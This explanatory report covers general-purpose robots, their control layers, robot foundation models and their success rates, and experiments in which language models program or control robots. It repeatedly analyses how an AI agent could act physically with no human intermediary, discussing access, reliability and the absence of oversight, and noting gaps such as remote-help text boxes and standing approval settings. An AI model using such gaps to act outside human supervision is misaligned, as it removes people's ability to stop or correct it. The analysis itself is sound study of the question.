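# General-purpose robots and remote robot fleets as a way for AI agents to act in the physical world

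## How a software instruction becomes robot movement

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different tasks with the same hardware, changing only its software or instructions. A language-model agent is a general AI model, such as Claude or GPT, that works through a task by calling tools, for example to run code, search the web or pay for something. If one of those tools is a robot, the agent is called a robot-use agent. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares such an agent to a puppeteer working a robot body.

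ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for the field's terms, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with some autonomy, and autonomy as the ability to do intended tasks from current state and sensing without human intervention. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, therefore classifies an arm that a person steers remotely as a "robotic device" rather than a robot (IFR, 2026). Everyday usage is looser, and some machines sold as robots run on their own software for a while and then under a person's control.

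### One request, layer by layer

When a person or an agent asks a robot to "put the cup in the sink", some part of the system has to turn that goal into a plan: drive to the counter, pick up the cup, carry it to the sink, let go. Each step uses a skill such as grasping. A policy, meaning a program or neural network that turns sensor readings into robot actions, performs the skill by outputting a stream of target positions for the hand or the joints. A simpler program converts those targets into motor torque.

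*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household system that works almost exactly this way. Given the command "place the dishes in the sink", the model controlling a wheeled robot with two arms first produced a subtask in words, such as "pick up the cup". It then generated target poses for the arms, grippers and torso, plus a speed for the wheels, at 50 targets a second. The model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network, pretrained on large and varied data, that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. This one network served as both the plan layer and the skill layer, with the planning part running less often. Only simple controllers ran below it, with no separate path planning or collision detection to stop a bad target from reaching the joints.

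Such controllers can be a single formula. *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) gives the one for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree:

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

The constant Kp works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and Kd damps the motion so that the joint does not overshoot. The calculation does not need camera images or information about objects such as a cup. It runs 200 times a second, while the policy above it runs 50 times a second.

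The gap in speed between layers widens toward the top. *HANDOFF* (2026), which also uses the G1, lists a rate for every layer. The reasoner that splits an instruction into tasks runs at 0.001 hertz, about once every 17 minutes, and uses text-matching rules, with a language model only as a fallback. A vision-language model that locates objects in the camera image runs every ten seconds. A skill selector runs 1 to 50 times a second, the whole-body controller 50 times, and joint tracking 500 times. The bottom layer runs 500,000 times as often as the top one.

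A robot that starts to tip has a fraction of a second to move a foot, so motor stabilization "cannot wait for task-level planning", according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory. In the design it recommends, a lower control layer accepts goals from above only within limits that engineers have verified, and it changes or refuses commands that would bring the robot near a fall, a collision or an overheated motor. The lower layer can check a language model's proposal to "go to the sink" in this way, but a network that sets motor torques directly leaves little room for later correction.

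| Layer | For the cup | Typical rate | Who or what can fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Put the cup in the sink" | Once per task | A person, an agent, or software that assigns work to many robots |
| Plan | Drive to counter, grasp, carry, release | Every few seconds to every few minutes | A language model, fixed rules, or a human operator giving steps in words |
| Skill | Path of the hand, closing of the gripper | About 5 to 200 times a second | A VLA or other policy, a scripted routine, a person steering remotely, or the language model itself |
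| Joint commands | Target angle for every joint, and balance on legs | About 50 to 1,000 times a second | A trained controller or classical control software |
| Motors | Torque | About 200 to 1,000 times a second | Control software on the robot |

Language models fit most easily into the two upper rows. *KinetIQ*, the robot company Humanoid's account of its own control software, puts them there because planning deals with discrete facts, such as whether the robot holds the cup, and so tolerates network delay and larger, slower models. The skill layer tolerates less delay. Humanoid's VLA predicts one to two seconds of motion at a time and computes the next stretch while the robot is still executing the current one. This hides some of the delay, but each prediction starts from a slightly old view of the scene. In what robotics researchers call direct control, the language model itself chooses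 each movement, with no trained policy in between. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, measured a speed gap of about two orders of magnitude for direct control of a legged robot.

A human operator can do the same jobs as the software. In teleoperation, a remote person moves the robot directly, doing the work of the skill layer. In remote assistance, the robot drives itself and a remote person advises or unblocks it, for example by typing "use the other hand". Humanoid's *Introducing KinetIQ* describes a system that allows both. Its skill network estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. If the estimate stops falling, the planning layer can try again, change the goal or request a person, who then helps by sending written instructions or taking over the joints. An AI agent could also send instructions this way, because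 a text box built for a remote helper will accept text from a program. Teleoperation also produces training data. Somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

A fleet is a group of robots that one operator runs through shared software. The company Humanoid adds another software layer on top to manage its fleet, which takes jobs from warehouse or factory systems, assigns them to particular robots, and lets human staff pause, reassign or override the work. Under a robot-as-a-service (RaaS) contract, the customer pays to use a robot that the provider owns and maintains. IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom* reports that more and more companies are choosing to subscribe or rent rather than buy. An agent with a budget could in principle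 hire robot time this way without owning a robot, though the provider would still run the software between the agent and the motors.

### Robot bodies

How much of this machinery an agent needs depends on the robot's body. A stationary arm is the easiest case. The Franka Panda, a common laboratory model that Berman and colleagues tested in simulation, has seven joints and a fixed base, so it cannot fall over. If the controller takes ten seconds to respond, the arm stays where it is. Berman and colleagues consider it already plausible for a language model to control a stationary arm in laboratory automation and light manufacturing.

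A mobile manipulator, which is a wheeled base with one or two arms, can drive between a cup and a sink in different parts of a room and stand still without having to balance. The robots that Black and colleagues used have two six-joint arms and a torso that moves up and down, and each movement command consists of 18 or 19 numbers. Four-legged robots, or quadrupeds, can handle stairs and rough ground but usually have no hands. Unitree's Go2 has 12 joints, and an operator normally drives it by giving a pretrained walking policy a forward, sideways and turning speed, much like using a joystick.

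A humanoid has a roughly human body plan, usually with two arms and two legs. The G1 has 29 powered joints: seven in each arm, six in each leg and three at the waist. Lifting a cup shifts the robot's weight, so its arms and legs always constrain each other. A slow planner can use the robot only if a fast controller keeps it upright. A general-purpose robot need not be humanoid. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 survey for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain judged that the humanoid form is rarely the best suited to industrial work.

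### From scripted arms to language models

For decades, a single script contained a robot's goal, plan and skill. For example, an engineer would program an arm to weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Most industrial robots still follow scripted or teleoperated routines, according to Rivière and Denain. Such a robot cannot act on its own on an instruction like "put the cup in the sink".

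*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system that used a language model in the plan layer. SayCan had a list of pretrained skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At every step, it multiplied the language model's probability that a skill's description was a sensible next step by a learned estimate of the probability that the skill would succeed from where the robot stood. The robot ran the skill with the highest product, and the cycle repeated until the model chose "done". Told about a spilled drink, a language model alone might suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot could not use, whereas SayCan had the robot find a sponge and bring it over. Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, with Google's PaLM as the language model, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried out the instruction 74% of the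 time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), also from Google, worked at a lower level by having OpenAI's Codex model write the robot's program. The researchers supplied functions for finding objects and for moving, and the model combined them into Python code with loops and conditions, for instance to keep moving right until an apple came into view. The robot could then follow instructions for which nobody had trained a skill, like moving a can "a bit to the right". On simulated tabletop tasks with new instructions and new objects, the system succeeded in 80% of trials on multi-step tasks and 62% on tasks that required spatial reasoning. It could do only what the supplied functions allowed, and the researchers could not tell beforehand whether a given program would work.

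Both systems relied on movements that someone else had already built. Between 2024 and 2026, pretrained networks took over much of that work. Rivière and Denain found that by February 2026, every leading company attempting the hardest household and industrial tasks used one. In 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* announced a humanoid whose balance network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. General language models also became candidates again for controlling robots directly. In September 2026, Isola still considered robots under their control far less capable than dedicated systems, but thought the larger change would be how quickly such control could spread, since it runs in the cloud and doesn't have to be built separately for each machine.

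### Three conditions for acting without a person

A human intermediary is a person who must relay, approve or carry out an agent's instruction before anything moves. An agent can do without one only if three conditions hold for the same robot and task. The agent must have access, meaning that its commands reach the robot and the robot executes them. The robot must be reliable enough at the task. The work must also be free of oversight, meaning that nobody is obliged to supervise it and nobody will step in to stop it.

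Giving an AI access to a robot may take very little engineering. Isola points out that a software update would only have to pass the robot's sensor data to the AI and the AI's commands back to the actuators. He presumes that users would grant permission and warns that hackers could abuse the same channel. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves, but did much better when they could direct a pretrained controller. Open access to every motor may therefore be less useful to an agent than access to a few good skills.

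A robot can receive the right instructions and still fail at the task. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer-opening skills to SayCan, the system planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed a third of them. Longer tasks are more likely to fail. Figure's best-known video shows its humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 actions. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently, and the robot could not recover from a mistake, the whole task would succeed about 54% of the time. Recovering from mistakes raises that rate, and in many systems a person handles the recovery.

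Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed warehouse arm, calls for human help in the rare cases it cannot handle, and roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of such deployments above 99%. The customer gets a dependable service, but because staff are on call, this is weaker evidence of how reliable the robot is on its own. Staff who come to free a jammed gripper can also notice that the robot is doing something nobody ordered. Fewer jams mean fewer such visits, so better reliability somewhat reduces oversight. A law, an insurer or a cautious site manager can still require a person at the stop button of a robot that almost never fails.

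Even a robot as dependable as the welding arm is no use to an outside agent if it takes commands only from the plant's own controller. Leaving a robot unattended doesn't make it better at its job either, and one that gets stuck at night stays stuck until morning. A single robot that meets every condition would make little practical difference, so the number of capable, connected robots in service also matters.

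### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Tests of robot models give evidence of reliability through success rates, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. These rates apply only to the objects, rooms and tasks tested. Performance on anything absent from training, known as transfer, has to be shown separately, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming it. Experiments that connect a language model to a robot show whether such an agent can do the task at all, usually in a laboratory or simulator where the researchers have granted it full access and are ready to reset things.

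A company video proves that a robot did something at least once. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts for its dishwasher video, and that nobody knows how the robot would cope with a different kitchen. Operating records from paying customers are better evidence, since the work has to be worth the money, but they need a count of interventions, meaning the times a person had to correct, restart or take over the robot. Without that count, a good throughput figure may be partly due to help from staff. Rivière and Denain grade tasks on a scale that runs from early research, through significant limits in the lab, laboratory validation and pilot, to production deployment, and in early 2026 most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects had not left the laboratory.

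Production counts give the maximum number of robots an agent could use, but not how many work without help or accept outside commands. Access documents and security reports cover whether robots accept outside commands, though a flaw reported in one model's software may be fixed in the next update. Laws and safety standards set out where a person must supervise, while inspectors and accident reports can show whether anyone does so at a given site. Forecasts combine all of this evidence with judgment, and they go out of date quickly when the models they rest on improve every few months.

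## How robot foundation models work and how often they succeed

A robot foundation model is a policy that developers first train on large, varied data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. Most of the leading ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs). How often they succeed depends mainly on how closely a test resembles the training data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on robots that had never done the task. The humanoid maker Figure measured a 56% success rate in September 2026, when it sent robots into homes they had never entered.

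### How developers build a VLA

Training starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. It can match the word "cup" to a picture of a cup before any training on robot data. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues started with Gemma 3, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, and attached a network of 860 million parameters that they call an action expert. This network converts Gemma 3's internal signals into movements.

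Teleoperated demonstrations come next. Each recording contains the camera images, joint positions and commands. Annotators then describe each stretch of the recording in words, for example "open the fridge door". Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make this quantity as large as possible:

average over the data of log π_θ(next 50 actions | recent observations, prompt)

Here π_θ is the probability the network assigns to a stretch of movement, given recent sensor readings and the instruction in the prompt. A high value means the network would have moved much as the demonstrator did. In practice the developers optimise an approximation, because the action expert does not give an exact probability.

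Every hour of teleoperation data takes one person and one robot, so developers add other sources. Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in real homes for π0.5, its 2025 model. Rivière and Denain put the number of homes at around 104. The company added recordings from other robots, laboratory data and web images, and the resulting model performed nearly as well in new homes as one trained in the test homes.

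Some developers collect training data by recording people, without using a robot. For *RDT2*, a general-purpose robot model, its developers collected over 10,000 hours of household demonstrations with a portable hand-held device. According to *Introducing Index*, Figure first tried buying data, but vendors could not meet its needs for volume, variety and quality, so it built an app through which people supply recordings of physical activity. In an earlier Figure experiment, *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned to follow spoken or written directions through cluttered rooms by training on human video alone.

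More training data can make a robot worse if much of it is poor. Some demonstrators fold a shirt quickly and neatly, others slowly or with mistakes, and a network that imitates all of them performs somewhere in between. To address this, Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. They tested the labels by training eight models on laundry data, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, each with and without labels. The larger, lower-quality sets could reduce performance without labels, but with them performance kept improving as the data grew, so even failed attempts were useful for training.

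### From camera images to movement

When π0.7 runs, its prompt contains the task, the next subtask, and the same types of labels used in training. The operator's software sets these labels to quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near that of the fastest training recordings. The network also receives images from up to four cameras, with up to six past frames from each, one second apart. The past frames matter for tasks like finding an object that the robot saw earlier.

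The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 consecutive movement commands. This method, flow matching, lets the network produce one of several reasonable movements instead of averaging them. If some demonstrators reached around a bottle on the left and others on the right, the average path would hit the bottle.

On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, the 50 predicted commands cover one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer prediction, so the network corrects the robot's movements two or three times a second. Because computing a prediction takes time, Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that the movements would still join smoothly.

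*Helix* describes Figure's first model of that name, which splits the work between two networks. The slower one interprets the scene and the instruction and passes a compressed summary to the fast one, which outputs actions 200 times a second. The fast network can then react to a partner robot's hand while the slower one is still computing the next goal.

### Fine-tuning, practice and coaching

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. It takes much less data than training from scratch, though the amount varies a lot. Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics", from December 2025, was a set of hard manipulation challenges that included opening a door with a key. For most of them, the company collected under nine hours of data per task. Rivière and Denain report that reliability across those challenges averaged around 52%. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations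 to teach a robot an easy version of shoe lacing and 3,000 to teach it a messier version. The robot succeeded 70% of the time on the easy version and 40% of the time on the messier one.

Robots can also improve from their own attempts. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that led to better results. Physical Intelligence used this method in November 2025 to raise the success rate and speed of its π*0.6 model, and by March 2026 had a version that needed only a few hours of data for precise tasks. Each training run produced a model specialised in one task.

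Ai and colleagues then added the specialists' recordings, including attempts from earlier evaluations, to the training data for π0.7. The single general model performed about as well as the specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It completed more boxes per hour than the specialists did, and more of the hardest laundry items. When the researchers removed either the recordings of robots' own attempts or the speed and quality labels, performance fell on every task they compared, especially in throughput. As recently as February 2026, Rivière and Denain had written that the best results on the harder tasks required fine-tuning.

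Coaching in words takes the least effort of these methods. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a short account of the model, describes a test with an air fryer. Asked only to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts and finished part of the job. It did much better when a person gave it one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". After several coached runs, the researchers trained a planning model on the instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a coach. Ai and colleagues tried this on five kitchen tasks. The uncoached robot performed nearly as well as the coached one on each, with no further teleoperation.

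A language-model agent could take the coach's place if it can see what the robot is doing and judge when a step is finished. The robot model must also be able to follow unfamiliar instructions. The company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, mostly could not do this when the researchers coached them through the same appliances.

### Other routes to a general robot model

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will look next. 1X, a humanoid maker, pretrains a model to generate video and derives the robot's movements from the predicted images. This is appealing because ordinary video contains a lot of information about how objects move, even though it doesn't record any robot's joint angles.

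π0.7 can combine the two approaches by working with a separate image-generating model, which draws how the scene should look from each camera at the end of the current step. The VLA uses these pictures as goals, and they are refreshed every four seconds or whenever the subtask changes. The pictures helped most when words left the movement unclear. In one test by Ai and colleagues, the robot needed them to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when every demonstration in the data went the opposite way.

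Skild AI trains on simulated robots with many different bodies. A simulator can produce millions of falls, jams and odd robot shapes without risking hardware, and Skild's model adapts to jammed motors and missing limbs while running. Skills learned in simulation transfer to real robots more reliably for walking and driving than for handling objects, because the contact forces involved in handling are harder to simulate. Generalist AI instead relies on a large collection of recordings of real robots handling real objects.

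Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T are VLA models. Rivière and Denain report that Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged and unplugged power, USB and network cables at the front of a computer, and maintained its performance when researchers physically disturbed the robot.

Figure's Helix 02, from early 2026, started from a vision-language model, as is usual. Its newest model, Helix 2.5, from September 2026, started from random weights and learned first from Index, the company's collection of human recordings, and then from robot demonstrations of particular chores. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技, reports that Index takes in about 35 minutes of human activity every second and that Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training Helix.

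### Success rates in familiar and unfamiliar places

Broad pretraining seems to help. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute compared one fine-tuned pretrained model with models that had each been trained on a single task, using about 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all the tasks. Rivière and Denain treat this as early evidence that robotics is repeating what happened with language models, where fine-tuning a general model overtook training from scratch.

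If a robot's true success rate is 80%, a test of 20 attempts will nearly always produce a figure somewhere between 60% and 95%, so it can easily rank two similar models in the wrong order. Toyota's 47,000 simulated runs remove most of that noise, though simulated cloth and friction differ from the real thing. The comparison concerns which training method is better, and a model that beats every specialist can still be too unreliable to run unsupervised.

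Ai and colleagues tested transfer to a different robot by having π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The company had gathered its folding data on shorter, lighter arms and had none for the UR5e. The robot succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried the task on the same arms. The robot also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robot usually approached at a tilt.

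That result is impressive, but it compares the model with people operating an awkward machine they had never used for the job. The operators would presumably improve with practice, and someone folding by hand would hardly ever fail. If skills transfer between robot bodies, the practical gain for an agent is that a skill taught on a cheap laboratory arm could become available on the robots it can access.

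Figure's test is the largest of its kind with a humanoid. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its robots made 420 attempts at three chores there. To pass, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room, fold towels completely and place them in a basket, or make a bed with the pillows and the corners of the duvet flat and in the top third. There was no partial credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to intervene for safety. The robots succeeded 237 times (56%). 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind.

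Figure called the test "zero-shot", which here meant that the homes and objects were new to the model. The model had already learned all three chores from robot demonstrations in other places, and reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding in the test were absent from those demonstrations. The test therefore doesn't show whether the robot could do an unfamiliar chore.

To measure what the human recordings contributed, Figure trained a second model with the same architecture, robot demonstrations and settings, but without Index. It succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 56% for the model trained with Index. The gap is very unlikely to be chance. With 420 attempts, the margin of error on the 56% is about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more because attempts in the same home resemble each other.

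The 9% needs some care because the comparison model had no pretraining, which makes it a weaker baseline than a VLA that starts from a vision-language model. Figure's comparison of Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 is more informative. Helix 02 needed data from the place where it would work, while 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much task data in 30 homes it had never seen.

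Index also included recordings of people doing the tested chores. No single chore made up more than 1.9% of it, but Index grew by 35 minutes of recording per second, so 1.9% of one day's intake would be over 900 hours. The robot had a lot of human folding to learn from, and it might do worse at chores that few people record.

A customer could expect the robot to fail at these three chores in nearly half of its attempts. Rivière and Denain guess that many consumers would buy a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with above 90% reliability, even if it cost around $20,000. Figure's result is well below that threshold, as is π0.7's 60% to 80% success rate on unfamiliar tasks.

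### Benchmarks that several models share

Success rates from different companies are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tasks, objects and pass marks. Shared benchmarks use the same ones for every model. One of them, NVIDIA's RoboLab, ranks robot models in simulation on 120 tasks, with 10 or 25 attempts at each. An agentic language model has the highest score, completing 86.0% of its attempts. The highest-scoring VLA, BiMind v0.5, completed 49.2%. π0.5 completed 28.0%, the original π0 5.0%, and GR00T N1.6, NVIDIA's own VLA, 7.2%.

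Models built around world prediction do about as well as VLAs. Praxis-1 reached 46.2% and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy 36.8%. Most models score lower on tasks that involve more subtasks and reasoning. π0.5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts at simple tasks and 13.5% at complex ones, while GR00T N1.6 failed all 170 of its attempts at complex tasks.

π0.5 is also the newest Physical Intelligence model on the board, so RoboLab does not show what π0.7 would score. Its success rate for π0.5 looks poor beside the company's own results in real homes, and the likeliest reason is that RoboLab poses many different tasks without fine-tuning. The success rate also counts only completed attempts. RoboLab publishes a separate score that rewards more than completion, and there π0.5 gets 43.4. GR00T N1.6 gets 11.9 on the complex tasks, although it completed none of them. A buyer who fine-tunes a model for one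 job should expect more than 28%. An agent that sends arbitrary requests to a robot running the stock model is in a situation closer to the benchmark.

RoboArena, an open-source benchmark on real robots, ranks general policies by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. NVIDIA reports that models' rankings in the RoboLab simulator correlate strongly with their rankings on RoboArena. This supports using the simulator to compare models. It is weaker evidence that RoboLab's percentages are accurate, because Elo measures relative performance, and the best of several unreliable models still gets the highest rating.

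### Epoch AI's ratings and the problem of transfer

In their survey, Rivière and Denain judged 14 concrete tasks on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, then placed each task on their five-level scale.

| Level | Meaning | Tasks at this level in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
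| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in limited places | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
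| Production deployment | Robots do paid work at the required safety and quality | Picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |

The levels depend more on how difficult the surroundings are than on how hard the job looks. Robots that inspect pipes 50 metres under water are in production, but robots that wipe kitchen counters are not. A vehicle can be 10 centimetres off course without consequences, but a robot hand that misses a glass by 10 centimetres fails to grasp it. Warehouse operators can also arrange shelves, lighting and containers to suit the robot.

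A household robot has to cope when a family buys new pans or a different duvet, so Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new homes and objects the bottleneck between demonstrations and practical use. They found evidence of such transfer for laundry and tidying, but almost none for other household tasks. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as a person, but this worried Rivière and Denain less because nobody has to watch a robot fold laundry.

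Parts of this table are out of date because of results since February. The trash rating was based on no robot having removed a bag from an indoor bin. π0.7 can now replace the bag in a trash can when told to "take out the trash", though Epoch's version of the task also includes carrying the bag to an outdoor bin. For cooking, Rivière and Denain noted that people still had to peel and cut the ingredients. π0.7 peels carrots and cucumbers and slices a zucchini, and it can learn to use an appliance from very little data when coached in words. Nobody has combined these skills into a full recipe, so cooking has moved up by at most one level.

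The evidence for tidying is stronger than it was in February, when Figure had shown it only in what looked like a controlled room and the evidence of transfer came from Physical Intelligence. Helix 2.5 added results from 30 homes, including a count of failures. The robot left the job unfinished 44% of the time, which few customers would pay for, and that is a reason to leave the task at "validated in lab". Folding towels for commercial laundries, where the company DYNA already has robots at work, is a simpler job with uniform items.

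### How small errors add up

The estimate for Figure's dishwasher run, at 99% per action, is one case of a general formula. If a task has n independent steps, each with success probability p, and the robot can't recover from a failed step, its chance of finishing is p^n. At 99% per step, it would finish a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
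|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To finish the 50-step job 99% of the time, a robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.98% of the time, so a robot that looks almost perfect at picking up objects can be a poor choice for an afternoon of housework. By the same calculation, if Helix 2.5 tidied living rooms at its overall success rate of 56%, with 14 toys to put away, it would have put each toy in the basket about 96% of the time.

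The formula underestimates success for a robot that notices its mistakes. If the robot can retry each failed step once, with the same 99% chance of success, a step fails only one time in 10,000 and the 50-step job succeeds 99.5% of the time. If half of the failures can't be fixed, because the glass broke or the toy rolled under the sofa, the job succeeds about 78% of the time. The ability to detect and undo errors can raise the success rate of a long job more than another percentage point of reliability on each step.

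Robots are getting better at recovering from mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes Helix 2.5 missing the last object in a room, changing its angle and trying again without help. Retrying within a policy works when the mistake is visible straight away. Correcting a skipped step or a bowl put in the wrong cupboard may require a planner that remembers the whole task, and a language-model agent would suit that role.

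Estimating a task's success rate by compounding the chance of failure at each step suits steps where a robot can make a mistake it cannot easily take back, like dropping a plate. It doesn't suit every decision a policy makes, because the next movement command corrects most small errors a fraction of a second later. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes two humanoids resetting a bedroom in two minutes and counts "thousands of consecutive correct decisions" at the rate the policy runs. If each of those decisions had an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, the robots would essentially never finish.

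### Company tests and edited demonstrations

Companies ran most of these tests on their own robots, which limits the conclusions even when the results are accurately reported. Figure chose the three chores, and a different three, involving drawers or wet dishes, might have given 20% or 80%. Figure counted any safety intervention as a failure, a strict rule that makes the 56% more credible but also means that people were on hand. Staff also reset the scene before each attempt, so the 56% does not cover a robot that must start its next chore in the mess left by the last one.

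The pass rate counts all 183 failures equally. A slightly crooked towel counts the same as a lamp on the floor, although only the second would make someone unwilling to leave the robot alone in a house. For an agent acting without a person nearby, the worst failures matter at least as much as the pass rate.

In a large dataset, it is hard to tell familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. Ai and colleagues excluded recordings from their generalisation tests from the training data, but still warn that related skills may be present under another label. When Physical Intelligence looked for the source of π0.7's skill with the air fryer, a long search found two recordings of robots closing one, along with some data from a public collection. The robot combined these fragments into something new, but a customer with a more unusual appliance cannot count on the training data containing relevant examples.

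Videos are even weaker evidence, as The Decoder observed of Figure's dishwasher film. Rivière and Denain found details in several videos that made the robots' performance less impressive. In a Berkeley demonstration of shelf assembly, a person drove all the screws and the last plank had special handles for the robot. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. 1X's video of a humanoid watering plants did not appear to show autonomous operation. Makers also often speed up their videos, by as much as ten times for tidying.

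Longer, uncut recordings make it harder to exaggerate a robot's abilities. Figure filmed a humanoid sorting packages for an hour at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. It also published about four hours of footage from the 30 homes. In one scene that 智东西 describes, the robot collects scattered objects in a minute and a half, and a person hands it the basket. In another, the robot takes more than five minutes to fold four towels.

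## Experiments that put a language model in charge of a robot

A general language model can operate a robot without any training on robots if it has suitable tools. Between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers connected such models to robot dogs, a drone, robot arms, wheeled robots and a Mars rover. The models' performance depended as much on the interface, meaning the commands they could give and the sensor readings they received, as on the model itself. In a simulated kitchen test that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 6% of its attempts with ordinary camera images and 32% when it also had a pointer that reported which object it was on and how far away that object was. Testing a model by itself therefore understates what it could do with a good controller. AI companies have since replaced nearly all the models in these experiments,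 so the scores are probably too low for the models of December 2026.

### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which eight of the company's researchers and engineers, all with little experience of robots, had a day to program a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They were randomly split into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had to get its robot to bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. The teams first used the maker's handheld controller. They then had to connect a laptop to the robot's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and steer the robot with their own program. The hardest part was writing software that made the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

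The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. It saved the most time on connecting to the robot, which is hard because the Go2 accepts several kinds of connection and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed one of the wrong claims, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once it had a video feed, it wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude did, but the program written with Claude was easier to use.

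The measured benefit could be too high or too low. The hint saved the unaided team time, which makes Claude's help look smaller than it was. But everyone on both teams used Claude at work every day, and people who suddenly lose a familiar tool probably struggle more than people who never had it. With only one team on each side, chance differences between the teams could also explain part of the gap.

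In the one near-accident, the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot kept going until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off. People made the arithmetic mistake, but the robot would have obeyed the same command from a program.

Before the event, Anthropic had tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the work alone, but the model got stuck at connecting to the robot. By June 2026 a newer model could do most of the job. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks from the original experiment and timed three runs, which they report in *Project Fetch: Phase two*. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team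 without it 361. Opus 4.7 wrote about 1,000 lines of code, compared with more than 10,000 for the team with Claude.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and line it up for a push toward the starting point, but it controlled the pushes poorly. People who steered by hand had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next push. One of Anthropic's researchers with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetches the ball, so the robot is capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely do the same with more time and supporting software. The model's big speed advantage came from choosing the right way to connect and writing code that worked, which language models already do well on a computer, but these skills don't help much with controlling a rolling ball.

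A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot and typed the first prompt. The researcher also acted as a human intermediary by approving the model's commands and each move to the next task. Ilie and colleagues do not say whether the researcher ever refused a command. Approval of commands is a setting in the software, so an owner could give the model standing permission, but somebody would still have to plug in the cable or leave the robot reachable over a network.

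### Writing the software for a drone

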